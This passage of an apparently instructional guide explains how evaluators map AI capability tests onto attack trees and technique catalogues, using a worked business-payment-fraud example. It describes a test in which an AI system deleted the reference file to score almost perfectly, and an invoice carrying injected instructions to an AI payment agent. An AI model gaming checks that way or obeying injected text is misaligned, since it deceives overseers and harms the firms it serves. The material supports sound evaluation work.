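| S5 | Fraud succeeds | Fraud fails |

A "no" at S1 and a "no" at S3 both lead to the question about S6, because either answer leaves only the diversion branch. Merging these paths keeps the diagram small. The imagined attack with four billion routes would need only 64 questions, one per leaf.

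To recover the routes, the analyst follows every path that ends in success and writes down the steps marked "yes". This diagram has seven such paths, and five of them give the routes. The other two give {S1, S4, S6, S8} and {S1, S5, S6, S8}, where the fraudster gathers details about the staff but never uses them. The analyst drops these two sets because they contain R3 and R4. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022), a paper on fault trees, explains how software can instead rebuild the diagram so that only the minimal sets are left.

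In the worst case, a diagram is still exponentially large. Its size depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is itself NP-hard. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues report, however, that good rules of thumb exist and that diagrams for attack trees are often small. A team with only eight steps doesn't need this software.

### Turn the routes into blocking sets

To block the fraud, a defender has to stop at least one step in every route. Mathematicians call a set of steps that does this a hitting set. The interesting ones are minimal, meaning that removing any step from the set would leave a route open. *BFL* (2022), a paper on a logic for fault trees, gives a small example with two routes that have two steps each and none in common. Picking one step from each route gives the four minimal hitting sets.

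With five overlapping routes, picking by hand is error-prone. A more reliable method, which Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, describe, is to swap every AND with OR and expand the tree again. To stop an OR node, the defender must stop all of its children. To stop an AND node, stopping one child is enough. The payment tree becomes:

S8 OR ( [S1 OR (S2 AND S3)] AND [(S4 AND S5) OR S6] AND S7 )

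Expanding this gives one set from S8 and 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 from the rest:

- {S8}
- {S1, S6, S7}
- {S1, S4, S5, S7}
- {S2, S3, S6, S7}
- {S2, S3, S4, S5, S7}

You can check each set against the five routes. For example, {S1, S6, S7} blocks R1 and R2 at S1, R3 and R4 at S6, and R5 at S7.

In the fault tree literature, a route is a "minimal cut set" and a blocking set is a "minimal path set", because it keeps the system working. Papers on networks use these terms the other way round. *Fast-MCS* (2026) starts from the minimal paths between two points of a network and finds the cut sets that would disconnect them, which is the same operation as going from routes to blocking sets. Its algorithm repeatedly splits the list of paths by whether each one contains the most frequent element. In the payment tree, that element would be S8, which is in every route.

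Mauw and Oostdijk use the cost of defending against every attack as an example of something a bottom-up calculation gets wrong, because they define it by adding up the cheapest defence for each attack. If every defence cost 1, the payment tree would cost 5 to defend on their definition, although stopping S8 for 1 is enough. If a defence counts for every route that uses the step it stops, a bottom-up calculation works on a tree without shared steps. It adds under OR and takes the minimum under AND. For the payment tree it gives 1, and without S8 it would give 3, the size of {S1, S6, S7}.

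A tree with an enormous number of routes may have very few minimal blocking sets. The imagined attack with 32 stages and two ways of doing each has only 32 such sets, one per stage, and each contains two steps. If the attacker instead has 32 alternatives, each with two steps of its own, there are only 32 routes, but every blocking set needs at least 32 steps. It is therefore much easier to argue inability for a long attack with a few unavoidable stages than for a goal with many short routes to it.

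### Showing ability and showing inability

Demonstrating danger takes one complete route. An inability argument takes failure on every step of a blocking set:

- **Ability:** there is a route on which every step succeeds.
- **Inability:** there is a blocking set on which every step fails.

If the evaluators have a clear result for all eight steps, exactly one of these is true. If some steps are untested, it may be impossible to tell which. The number of steps that a model passes or fails is a poor guide, as three possible sets of results show:

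| Results for the eight steps | What follows |
|---|---|
| Succeeds at S7 and S8, fails the other six | R5 is open |
| Fails S8, succeeds at the other seven | Every route is blocked |
| Fails S1 and S6, untested on S7, succeeds at the rest | Undecided until somebody tests S7 |

Showing that a model can complete a route also takes care, because passing separate tests of each step is enough only if the steps fit together. If the login from S4 lacks the permission that S6 needs, a model could pass tests of S4, S6 and S8, but those results wouldn't show that R3 works. To be confident, the evaluators would have to run the route from start to finish, or at least check that each step produces what the next one needs.

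Testers also need to define "fails". A model that writes a convincing message once in twenty attempts fails most of the time, but a fraudster who can recognise a convincing message can get one in about twenty attempts.

### Can the attacker get the missing step elsewhere?

The results so far cover only the model, but the attacker has to complete the route. A step the model fails blocks a route only if the attacker cannot complete that step alone, with another tool, or with another model.

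Suppose the model fails S2, S3, S6 and S7. This is a blocking set, so the fraud looks impossible. But the fraudster in the example writes passable business English and may be able to write the message himself. If so, a failure at S2 doesn't stop him, and the evaluators should cross out both blocking sets that include it. That leaves {S8}, {S1, S6, S7} and {S1, S4, S5, S7}. If he can also find out enough about the firm's staff and suppliers from public sources, the evaluators should cross out the two sets that include S1 as well. Whether the fraud is blocked then depends on whether the model fails S8 and whether he could move the money out without the model.

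If he could, then he can do at least one step in every blocking set. Any collection of steps that includes one from every blocking set contains a complete route, so he already has one, in this case R1. He could have committed the fraud without the model, so the model's failures could not have prevented it. The evaluators can still ask about uplift, for instance whether the model would let him defraud many more firms, but they can't answer that with an inability argument.

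Other tools matter for the same reason. A model that produces only text will fail S3, but an attacker can still complete that step if a separate program can imitate voices. Testers should ask what the attacker can do with the model and everything else he has.

Several models together can also be more dangerous than any of them alone. Suppose one model fails S1, S6 and S7 but manages everything else, while another manages only S6. The first fails a blocking set, and so does the second, because it fails S8, so each developer could correctly report that its model cannot complete any route. But a fraudster with access to both models could complete S4, S6 and S8, which together make up R3. An inability argument that was sound when written can later fail in the same way if another company releases a model that can do the missing step.

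This standard is probably impossible to meet for payment fraud, because an ordinary criminal can complete so many of the steps with other tools. It may be possible to meet for harms that require rare skills or equipment. The threat model also limits what the attacker has, and evaluators can defend those limits openly. An inability argument should rest on steps that are hard to complete by other means, even if a different blocking set would be easier to test.

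### Safeguards have to cover a blocking set too

Once a model can perform the steps, the inability argument no longer holds and safety depends on safeguards, which must also block every route. Suppose the developer trains the model to refuse requests for deceptive messages and imitated voices. If the refusals hold and the fraudster has no other source of help, this closes R1 and R2 but leaves three routes open. Stopping S8 would close all three. Otherwise, somebody must stop S7 and either S6 or both S4 and S5. Van hamme and colleagues found the same pattern in the booking business, where a sandbox closed one way of sending data out but the risk score did not change.

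A refusal withholds only one model's help, so the question about other sources is relevant here too. Some safeguards outside the model apply whichever model the fraudster uses. For example, S6 becomes harder if the firm phones suppliers on a known number before it changes their bank details. Different organisations can also cover different parts of one blocking set, but a developer who relies on the firm's checks should say so, because many firms won't have them.

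Safeguards sometimes fail, and when one fails in a minimal blocking set, at least one route reopens. If the firm relies on {S1, S6, S7} and its phone check on bank details lapses, R3 and R4 reopen. Covering a second blocking set that shares no steps with the first gives some protection against this. {S8} is one such set, because the fraud still fails if the bank can freeze and return a suspicious payment that the other checks missed.

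## How to use technique catalogues to find missing branches

The five routes and their blocking sets follow from the eight steps on the payment tree. If the evaluators forgot a step, both lists are wrong, however carefully they expanded the tree. A technique catalogue can help because other people compiled it from attacks that these evaluators have probably never seen.

### What a catalogue entry is

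Each ATT&CK tactic, such as Initial Access (getting into the victim's systems), has a list of techniques, and many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. For example, phishing is a technique, and phishing with a malicious attachment is one of its sub-techniques. A procedure is one concrete way of carrying out a technique or sub-technique, such as the email that a particular gang sent to a particular company.

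MITRE publishes separate matrices for organisations' computer systems (Enterprise), mobile phones and industrial control systems. Version 20 of the Enterprise matrix, dated 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It includes what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, marks Direct Prompt Injection, Indirect Prompt Injection and Anti-Automation Evasion as new. Prompt injection means getting an AI system to follow instructions that an attacker has inserted into its input.

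Version 19, from April, had already added techniques in which attackers use AI themselves. The security company SCYTHE lists Generate Content and Query Public AI Services among that version's new techniques, along with Social Engineering, which has sub-techniques for impersonation and email spoofing.

Evaluators should be careful with Generate Content because they could file almost any test of a language model under it. The row would soon look well tested without showing what the content was for. Social Engineering is a better match for S2, writing a convincing message, because it describes what the fraudster is doing to the victim.

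The ATT&CK matrix lists techniques in a column under each tactic. An attack can skip a column or combine techniques from the same one, so the matrix can't be reliably read as an attack tree with AND between the columns and OR within them. A fraudster who deceives a clerk, for example, never enters the firm's systems, so he skips Initial Access. Within that column, External Remote Services (such as a remote login portal) and Valid Accounts (a working login) are often two parts of the same break-in.

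### Entries rest on observed attacks

ATT&CK records behaviour observed in real attacks. MITRE gives reasons for such a rule in the design document for a newer catalogue, the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), which MITRE (2026) announced on 9 April. In *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework*, Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) modelled F3 on ATT&CK and drew on fraud incidents, fraud analysts' experience, and four earlier frameworks from the financial and retail industries. They want the catalogue to cover threats that defenders are likely to meet, and to leave out theoretical techniques that are rare because of "difficulty of use or low utility".

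That rule makes sense for a bank's fraud team, which has real incidents to deal with. It suits AI evaluators less well, because a capable model might make unused methods practical. Suppose no criminal has used a method because it would take a skilled programmer a month. The catalogue would omit it, even though a model could provide a lot of uplift there. Evaluators should therefore use a catalogue to add branches, but should not delete a branch because the catalogue lacks it.

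F3 also requires that the financial institution be able to see the effects of a technique during the incident, and that the incident involve a cyber-based technique. If the fraudster recruits a clerk over a drink, and the clerk makes the payment from her own desk in the ordinary way, the bank can't see the recruitment and the fraud involves no hacking or malware. This form of route R5, the recruited insider, would probably fall outside F3, so a team that started from the catalogue instead of a tree might never think of it.

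### From the tree to the catalogue

The check has two directions. In the first, the evaluators take each step on the tree and look for the techniques that describe it. F3 is useful here because ATT&CK is mainly about computer intrusions:

| Step | Closest entry |
|---|---|
| S1 Gather details on staff and suppliers | ATT&CK: Gather Victim Org Information, Gather Victim Identity Information |
| S2 Write a convincing message | ATT&CK: Social Engineering |
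| S3 Imitate a manager's voice | ATT&CK: Social Engineering |
| S4 Obtain a login by deception | ATT&CK: Phishing for Information |
| S5 Exploit unpatched software | ATT&CK: Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| S6 Change a supplier's bank details unnoticed | F3: the Positioning tactic, which includes manipulating transaction parameters |
| S7 Recruit an insider | No clear match |
| S8 Move the money out | F3: the Monetization tactic |

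S2 and S3 share a catalogue entry, so replacing the steps with entries would lose the distinction between writing and speech. The evaluators should keep both the steps and the entries.

The evaluators flag S7 and ask why it has no match. A step can lack a match because its label is too vague, because it is outside the catalogue's scope, or because nobody has reported an attacker doing it. Only a vague label is a reason to change the tree. S7 seems clear enough, and the rules of F3 explain why it might not include a recruited insider.

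### From the catalogue to the tree

The evaluators find missing branches by working in the second direction. They take each technique under the relevant tactic and ask whether it could replace the step.

They have to choose the tactic with some care. S4 matches Phishing for Information, which ATT&CK lists under Reconnaissance, but the other techniques in that column are mostly ways of finding things out. The fraudster wants the login so that he can get into the firm's systems, which is the node above S4 on the tree. The place to look for substitutes is therefore Initial Access. Rees lists 11 techniques under it in version 20:

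| Technique | Could it replace S4? |
|---|---|
| Phishing | Already covered, as far as logins go, by S4 |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application | Already on the tree as S5 |
| Drive-by Compromise (attacking people's browsers when they visit a website) | Yes, but similar enough to S5 to go in a note there |
| External Remote Services | Not alone, because he would usually still need a login |
| Valid Accounts | Yes, if he can get a login without deceiving anyone |
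| Trusted Relationship (using an outside company's access) | Yes |
| Supply Chain Compromise (tampering with a product before the firm receives it) | Yes, with a great deal of work |
| Content Injection (inserting malicious content into network traffic) | Yes, if he controls the right part of the network |
| Hardware Additions | Yes, if he can connect a device at the firm |
| Replication Through Removable Media | Yes, if an infected device reaches the firm |
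| Wi-Fi Networks | Yes, if he can get within range |

Trusted Relationship is the best find. Many firms give an outside bookkeeper access to their accounts, and the fraudster could get in through the bookkeeper without approaching an employee. This route is distinct from S4 because a bookkeeper's login is more likely to let the fraudster edit supplier records.

Valid Accounts leads to another missing step. The evaluators had assumed that the fraudster would trick somebody into revealing a login, but he has a modest budget and might buy a stolen one instead. ATT&CK lists such purchases as Acquire Access, under Resource Development. Evaluators who searched only the Initial Access column would not have found that entry directly.

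The last three techniques in the table require a person or a device at or near the premises. If the threat model covers only a remote fraudster, the evaluators can exclude these techniques and say why. Supply Chain Compromise and Content Injection are harder to exclude because, although they seem to take far too much effort for one fraudulent payment, a better model might reduce that effort. The evaluators mark both on the tree as considered but not developed, leave them out of the count of routes, and plan to revisit them.

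That leaves two new steps:

- **S9** Get in through an outside bookkeeper's access
- **S10** Buy a stolen login

Both go beside S4 and S5, so the tree becomes:

S8 AND ( [S1 AND (S2 OR S3)] OR [(S4 OR S5 OR S9 OR S10) AND S6] OR S7 )

Expanding it again gives the five earlier routes and two more:

- **R6** {S6, S8, S9}: get in through the bookkeeper and divert a payment
- **R7** {S6, S8, S10}: buy a login and divert a payment

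The blocking sets change too:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| {S8} | {S8} |
| {S1, S6, S7} | {S1, S6, S7} |
| {S2, S3, S6, S7} | {S2, S3, S6, S7} |
| {S1, S4, S5, S7} | {S1, S4, S5, S7, S9, S10} |
| {S2, S3, S4, S5, S7} | {S2, S3, S4, S5, S7, S9, S10} |

Suppose a developer had argued that its model was safe because it failed S1, S4, S5 and S7. Twenty minutes with a public catalogue would have undermined that argument, because a fraudster can buy a login without the model's help. An argument based on S1, S6 and S7 survives, because the fraudster still has to change the bank details however he gets in. An inability argument is therefore safer if it rests on a step that many alternatives lead into, such as S6, than if it rests on a list of the alternatives. Even an argument based on S6 fails if the missing branch does not involve diverting payments.

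For that reason, the evaluators should repeat the check higher up the tree and ask what else could lead to the firm paying him. F3 has a technique called Create Fake Materials, with Fake Documents as a sub-technique. This includes the generic fake invoice, sent to thousands of firms, which the evaluators left out because they assumed nobody at this firm would pay it. They may keep that assumption, but they should now write it beside the tree.

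### When the catalogue changes but the tests do not

Catalogues change, and the changes can alter a coverage figure when nobody has run a new test. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describes the largest recent case. Version 19 split the Enterprise tactic Defense Evasion in two:

- **Stealth** covers hiding. The security tools keep running but don't notice the attacker.
- **Defense Impairment** covers interfering with the defences, for example by switching off a security tool or deleting logs.

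These descriptions come from Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), which explains that MITRE based the division on the attacker's intent. The distinction helps find routes because hiding from an alarm and disabling it can require quite different skills.

The tactic code for Defense Evasion was TA0005, as iThome's *MITRE* notes. MITRE kept that code for Stealth and gave Defense Impairment a new one, TA0112. A spreadsheet that looks up TA0005 will therefore still return a result, but for a narrower tactic than Defense Evasion.

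The size of the effect is easy to work out. Rees lists 31 techniques under Stealth and 18 under Defense Impairment in version 20, with none in both. Imagine that all 49 had been in the old column, and that a team had tested 14 of them, all to do with hiding:

| | Techniques | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA0005 as Defense Evasion | 49 | 14 | 29% |
| TA0005 as Stealth | 31 | 14 | 45% |
| TA0112, Defense Impairment | 18 | 0 | 0% |

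A chart of TA0005 over time would show coverage rising from 29% to 45%, even though the team had tested nothing new. It would show that Defense Impairment is entirely untested only if somebody added a row for it. If all 14 tests had been about disabling defences, TA0005 coverage would have fallen to zero.

Most of the underlying techniques did not change. Hermes Codex, an unsigned analysis, reports that 94% of Defense Evasion techniques only received a new tactic label, but still warns against a plain find-and-replace. It is therefore better to link tests to techniques and recalculate the tactic figures for each version.

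Techniques can move as well. In version 19 of the matrix for industrial systems, Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials became sub-techniques of a new technique, Insecure Credentials. A team that had tested only default credentials would have covered one of two techniques before the change and one of one after it.

New entries affect the figures in a more informative way, because they add known methods that the team has not tested. The Enterprise matrix grew from 222 techniques in version 19 to 227 in version 20, so a team that had tested 100 would see its coverage fall from 45% to 44%.

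Published claims also become harder to interpret. Anthropic mapped the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that together they had used AI for "all 14 tactics". ATT&CK has since split Defense Evasion in two, making 15 tactics, so a reader would have to check the techniques to learn whether the accounts covered both halves. F3 has a similar problem. Its rule is to reuse ATT&CK's identifier for any tactic ATT&CK already has, but it came out 19 days before the split and still lists Defense Evasion.

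A team should always state the catalogue version alongside its coverage figures. When the version changes, the team should recalculate its old figures before comparing them with the new ones. MITRE publishes a machine-readable list of changes with each release, which makes this much less tedious.

### Attacks on AI systems, and methods nobody has used yet

Most of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, doesn't belong on the payment tree, because there the criminal uses the AI model to help attack the firm.

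If the firm let an AI agent read invoices and prepare payments, the payment tree might need a fourth main branch. MITRE's *Indirect*, the ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection, describes malicious instructions that reach a language model through other material, such as text from a website or database. An invoice could also carry them, and the fraudster might then get his payment without deceiving an employee, stealing a login or recruiting anyone. The evaluators should write the assumption that people approve payments beside the root, so that a firm with such an agent knows the tree is incomplete.

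ATT&CK version 20 has its own entry for indirect prompt injection, so a team that uses both catalogues should put the two entries in one row. Otherwise a single test will appear to cover two methods.

ATLAS also has a way to include methods that no criminal has used. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for ATLAS introduced a field called technique maturity, with three grades of evidence:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
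- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red team exercise (a practice attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A catalogue that admits only observed attacks can use only the third maturity grade, realized. The other two grades let ATLAS list a technique before criminals adopt it. The ATLAS website now has a maturity filter, which *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) recommends for prioritising emerging or mature threats. An AI evaluator who used the filter to show only realized techniques would miss those listed under the other two grades.

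Evaluators can grade the steps on their own trees in the same way. Writing a convincing message to a clerk clearly counts as "realized". Someone might suggest that a model could correspond with hundreds of employees at once, looking for one who would take a bribe. If researchers had tried this only with volunteers in a study, evaluators could add it as a note to S7, graded "feasible". An idea that nobody has tried would need another label, perhaps "proposed", because even the lowest ATLAS grade requires a result.

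The grade describes only the evidence so far, so a feasible technique may be more dangerous than a realized one. Grades can also go out of date quickly because ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a team that relies on them should recheck them before each major evaluation.

### Harms without a mature catalogue

For some harms, most clearly biological weapons, there are too few real attacks to fill a catalogue. Evaluators have to rely much more on expert judgement there, and many of the available lists record the stages of an attack but not the alternatives within each stage.

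*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) presents the Bacterial Biothreat Schema, a list for attacks with bacteria that was built to structure the writing of test questions. A large set of unrelated questions can mislead, because a model might fail three quarters of them and still answer the quarter that together explain how to do one dangerous task.

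The team drafted the schema from the literature and their own expertise, then asked ten biosecurity experts what was missing or wrong. The final schema has 9 categories, such as Target Selection, Acquisition, Production and OPSEC (operational security), divided into 27 elements. The same experts identified 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight non-specialists then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask, and the team kept 1,361.

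The researchers had started with the idea of a "biothreat chain". They changed the name to "schema" because the experts' comments made it clear that the process has feedback loops and many alternative pathways. One element under Acquisition lists seven alternatives. The experts also marked each task as essential or merely preferred, and noted whether it applied only to certain agents, objectives or pathways. These labels translate fairly well into the terms of an attack tree:

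| Label on the task | Likely place in the tree |
|---|---|
| Essential in every case | A step on every route |
| Essential, but only on some pathways | A step within one branch of an OR |
| Preferred but not necessary | On no minimal route |

"Essential" here means that the experts could think of no way round the task. A task that really was essential in every case would be a blocking set by itself, like S8 in the fraud. A developer could then argue inability from failure on that task alone, so wrongly labelling a task essential would be a serious mistake. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could find a pathway the experts had not considered, and that, to their knowledge, none of the experts had ever planned or carried out a biological attack.

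Some of the selection rules suit a benchmark but leave gaps in a list of routes. The experts left out tasks common to many kinds of terrorism, although an attacker would still have to do them. They focused on requirements likely to stay stable for at least five years, so the list is more likely to miss newly possible shortcuts. They also removed questions that were easy to answer without an AI tool, which makes sense for measuring uplift, but anyone assembling a route also needs to know which steps the attacker can do unaided.

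*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) criticises the framework as "primarily task-centric" and lacking a view of misuse pathways across their whole lifecycle. This seems right about routes, because the schema records alternatives and dependencies but does not show which sets of tasks are enough for an attack. Somebody would still have to add the ANDs and ORs to work that out.

Other biological tests more closely follow a single sequence of steps. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends that the tasks in a benchmark match the steps of one pathway, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete it. This is a good way to show danger on that pathway. OpenAI has organised biological evaluations by five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A list like this can show that a whole stage has no test, but it has no place for alternatives within a stage. If each of the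 five stages had three alternatives, there would be 3⁵ = 243 routes. One test per stage would fill every row of the list but cover only one of those routes.

Influence operations, such as covert political propaganda, have a catalogue closer to ATT&CK. DISARM is an open framework that grew out of the earlier AMITT framework, whose makers extracted techniques from past disinformation campaigns. DISARM groups techniques under tactics, so evaluators can run the two-way check on it much as they would on ATT&CK. Like ATT&CK, it is weak on methods that nobody has used yet.

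| Catalogue | Basis for entries | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Observed attacks | Listed under each tactic, without AND or OR |
| F3 | Observed fraud with a cyber element | Same as ATT&CK |
| ATLAS | Research, exercises or real incidents | Same as ATT&CK, with maturity grades |
| Bacterial Biothreat Schema | Literature and expert judgement | Some pathways listed, and tasks marked if they depend on one |
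| OpenAI's five stages | A division of the process for testing | None, only stages |
| DISARM | Past influence campaigns | Listed under each tactic, without AND or OR |

If evaluators have only a list of stages, they can treat each stage as an outcome and ask how else an attacker could reach it. They should also ask whether the attacker could skip it. For example, a fraudster who changes a supplier's bank details doesn't need to contact the clerk who makes the payments.

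For biology, the finished tree may be too dangerous to publish. Ackerman and colleagues restrict the list of 117 tasks to vetted users and withhold the details of four of the nine categories from the public paper. This is reasonable, but it prevents most outsiders from looking for missing branches. A developer could still publish the number of alternatives under each category and the number it has tested, without naming any of them. An outside reviewer could at least see which categories have only one tested alternative, and ask a vetted expert to check the rest.

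## How to map AI tests onto steps, techniques and routes

After the catalogue check, the payment tree has ten steps and seven routes, and the evaluators can check which of these their tests cover. Most of this work is clerical, but a few decisions about what counts as a test can make the same set of tests look thorough or thin.

### Set up the table

Each test gets a row and each step gets a column. The fifty-one supplier impersonation tests differ only in details such as the supplier's name, so the evaluators put them in a single row and note the number of variants. If every variant had its own row, the table would look full even though the tests covered only one step.

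The evaluators can add technique columns without mapping the tests again, because they have already matched the steps to catalogue entries. But they should work out routes only from the step columns, because different steps, such as S2 and S3, can share an entry.

The top of the table should state the catalogue version. *Your ATs to Ts* (2025), which maps ATT&CK techniques to defensive tasks, states that it used version 16.1. That version had 203 techniques, while version 20 has 227. The tree also needs a version number, since every new branch changes its totals.

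### Decide whether a test covers a step

A useful rule is that a test covers a step only if a model that could not do the step would fail the test. Suppose a test gives the model a working login to a fictional firm's accounts system and asks it to change a supplier's bank details. This test covers S6 but not S4, even if the instructions describe how the fraudster tricked somebody into revealing the login.

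A test's title is a poor guide to what the test measures. Gekker and colleagues note that several teams have measured models' cyber abilities with challenges from CSAW, a hacking competition, although some of the challenges have little to do with security, such as finding the way through a maze. They also describe a debugging test that compared a system's output with the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, output nothing, and got an almost perfect score. Mapping that test from its description would have meant recording a debugging ability that the system never showed.

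Evaluators should therefore read some transcripts of successful attempts before they fill in a cell, and ask whether the model could have seen the answer in training. In another of Gekker and colleagues' examples, a model has to find a flaw in some code and exploit it to obtain hidden information. If the model remembers the flaw from its training data, the test measures only whether it can exploit a known flaw.

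### Grade each cell instead of ticking it

If a table marks every tested technique with a tick, a quiz question and a realistic exercise look the same. Khanom, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK*, assessed how well five public datasets of network traffic, which researchers use to develop intrusion detectors, cover the techniques that attackers use against banks. The best dataset covered 82.2% of the techniques, weighted by importance. Only 18.4 percentage points of that came from traffic that directly showed the technique. The other 63.8 came from related traffic, such as a general scan that might have included the technique. A table of ticks would show only the 82.2% total, without separating the two kinds of evidence.

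Their grades measure how closely the data match a technique. An AI evaluator also needs to know how demanding the test was. The scale below is this reference's own and not an industry standard:

| Grade | Kind of test | Example for S2, writing a convincing message | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Untested | None | Everything |
| 1 | Knowledge question | Pick the least believable of four payment requests | Whether the model can write one |
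| 2 | Isolated task | Write a request from a fact sheet about a fictional firm | Whether the model can find the facts and handle what follows |
| 3 | Task within a chain | Write a request from facts the model gathered itself, then answer the clerk's reply | Whether it works when somebody tries to stop it |
| 4 | Task against realistic defences | The same, but the clerk has had fraud training and the firm checks unusual requests by phone | Whether it works at firms with other defences |

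Grades 1 and 2 are separate because knowing about a step is different from doing it. In *OCCULT*, a MITRE framework for testing what language models can do in cyberattacks, DeepSeek-R1 answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025). To test what models could do, the researchers used other benchmarks, in which models acted as attackers in a simulated network. A quiz can also fill a table quickly, because one question may mention several techniques. As Gekker and colleagues note, a model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing or eliminating the other answers.

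Grades 2 and 3 are separate because an isolated task supplies whatever the earlier steps should have produced. In *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark built around attack scenarios, Irregular criticises traditional benchmarks on these grounds, because real campaigns involve uncertainty and steps that depend on one another. Misuse data also support this distinction. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, describes a group whose espionage campaign got the highest possible risk score. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It differed from them because an AI agent linked the techniques together with little human help, and ATT&CK has no entry for that.

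Grade 4 is separate because many realistic exercises have nobody defending the target. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists this as a limitation of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. A model that moves noisily through an undefended network might set off an alarm in a real one.

Evaluators should record each test's result beside its grade, because a higher grade makes a pass more worrying but doesn't always make a failure more reassuring. A model that fails to deceive a trained clerk at a firm that checks requests by phone might still deceive an untrained clerk at a firm that checks nothing. Failure at grade 3, where nobody was trying to stop the model, would be better evidence that it lacks the ability. Evaluators should therefore keep the grade of every test, not just the highest grade in each column.

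For some harms, nobody should run the tests that would earn the higher grades. A team that studies biological weapons will have to use questions and harmless substitute tasks for many steps. The table should show low grades for those steps, even though nothing better is possible.

### Have two people map the tests separately

Even with a written rule, people will disagree about borderline cells, so two people should fill in the table independently and then compare their answers.

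Khanom and colleagues provide some recent evidence on how often mappers agree, although their mappers were four language models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro). Each model got the same instructions, the same description of each dataset, and the same list of 68 techniques. For each technique it had to answer "direct", "indirect" or "none". The number of techniques on which the models agreed varied a lot between datasets:

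| Dataset | All four agreed | At least three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 44 of 68 | 63 of 68 (92.6%) |
| CICIDS2017 | 16 of 68 | 48 of 68 (70.6%) |
| UNSW-NB15 | 25 of 68 | 48 of 68 (70.6%) |
| UWF-ZeekData22 | 24 of 68 | 42 of 68 (61.8%) |
| CTU-13 | 18 of 68 | 34 of 68 (50.0%) |

Across all five datasets, the four models were unanimous on 37% of the mappings. That is low, given that they chose between three labels and had identical instructions and worked examples. Human mappers might do better or worse. The majority's answers weren't checked against a human mapping, so the study can't show how often they were right.

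The causes of disagreement are probably more useful than the percentages. CTU-13 labels its traffic by attack campaign, so a mapper has to guess which techniques each campaign contains. Other disagreements involved techniques that leave similar traces. An AI test that comes with only a title and a score would also force mappers to guess. Writing down what the model has to do at each stage would prevent this.

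High agreement can also be misleading. CIC-DDoS2019 contains only attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, so "none" is the right answer for most techniques, and mappers can agree on it without much thought. Coverage matrices have the same problem because most of their cells are empty. Suppose two people map five tests onto ten steps, which makes 50 cells. Each fills in six cells, and they have four in common, with the same grades:

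- Over all 50 cells, they agree on the 4 shared cells and the 42 that both left blank, which is 92%.
- Over the 8 cells that at least one of them filled in, they agree on 4, which is 50%.

The second figure is the one to report.

The mappers then discuss each disagreement. If they can't settle it, they enter the lower grade and mark the cell as disputed. Khanom and colleagues also chose the lower grade, "indirect", when the models split evenly between "direct" and "indirect". When the split was between "indirect" and "none", they excluded the technique, which removed 12 of the 68. Excluding techniques may be acceptable when describing a dataset, but a table meant to reveal gaps should keep the disputed column, because it may well be one of the gaps.

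### Count the steps and then the routes

Suppose the evaluators now have five kinds of test. To keep the arithmetic short, the table starts with the original eight steps and leaves out S9 and S10, the two that came from the catalogue:

| Test | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | S7 | S8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on a fictional firm | 2 | | | | | | | |
| Supplier messages (51 variants) | | 2 | | | | | | |
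| Role-play to obtain a login | | | | 2 | | | | |
| Break-in on a small simulated network | | | | | 3 | | | |
| Quiz on financial crime | | | | | | | | 1 |
| **Highest grade** | **2** | **2** | **0** | **2** | **3** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

Step coverage is the share of steps with a test. Here it is 5 of 8, or 62.5%, which sounds respectable. Route coverage is the share of routes whose every step has a test:

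| Route | Untested steps |
|---|---|
| R1 {S1, S2, S8}: written message | None |
| R2 {S1, S3, S8}: imitated voice | S3 |
| R3 {S4, S6, S8}: login by deception | S6 |
| R4 {S5, S6, S8}: unpatched software | S6 |
| R5 {S7, S8}: insider | S7 |

Only R1 is complete, so route coverage is 1 of 5, or 20%. The evaluators have tested two ways of getting into the firm's systems, but not what the fraudster would do once inside.

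If no step appears twice in the tree, the earlier method of counting routes without listing them gives the same answer. The evaluators write 1 for a tested step and 0 for an untested one:

S8 × [S1 × (S2 + S3) + (S4 + S5) × S6 + S7]

= 1 × [1 × (1 + 0) + (1 + 1) × 0 + 0] = 1

One more test would raise step coverage by the same amount wherever it went, but its effect on route coverage depends on the step:

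| Tests | Step coverage | Route coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The present five | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Add S3 | 6 of 8 (75%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Add S7 | 6 of 8 (75%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Add S6 | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Testing S6 adds more route coverage because S6 is the only untested step on two routes. Step coverage and route coverage can differ far more on a long attack. In the imagined attack with 32 stages and two ways of doing each, a team that tested both ways at 31 stages and neither at the last would have step coverage of 62 out of 64, or 97%, and route coverage of zero.

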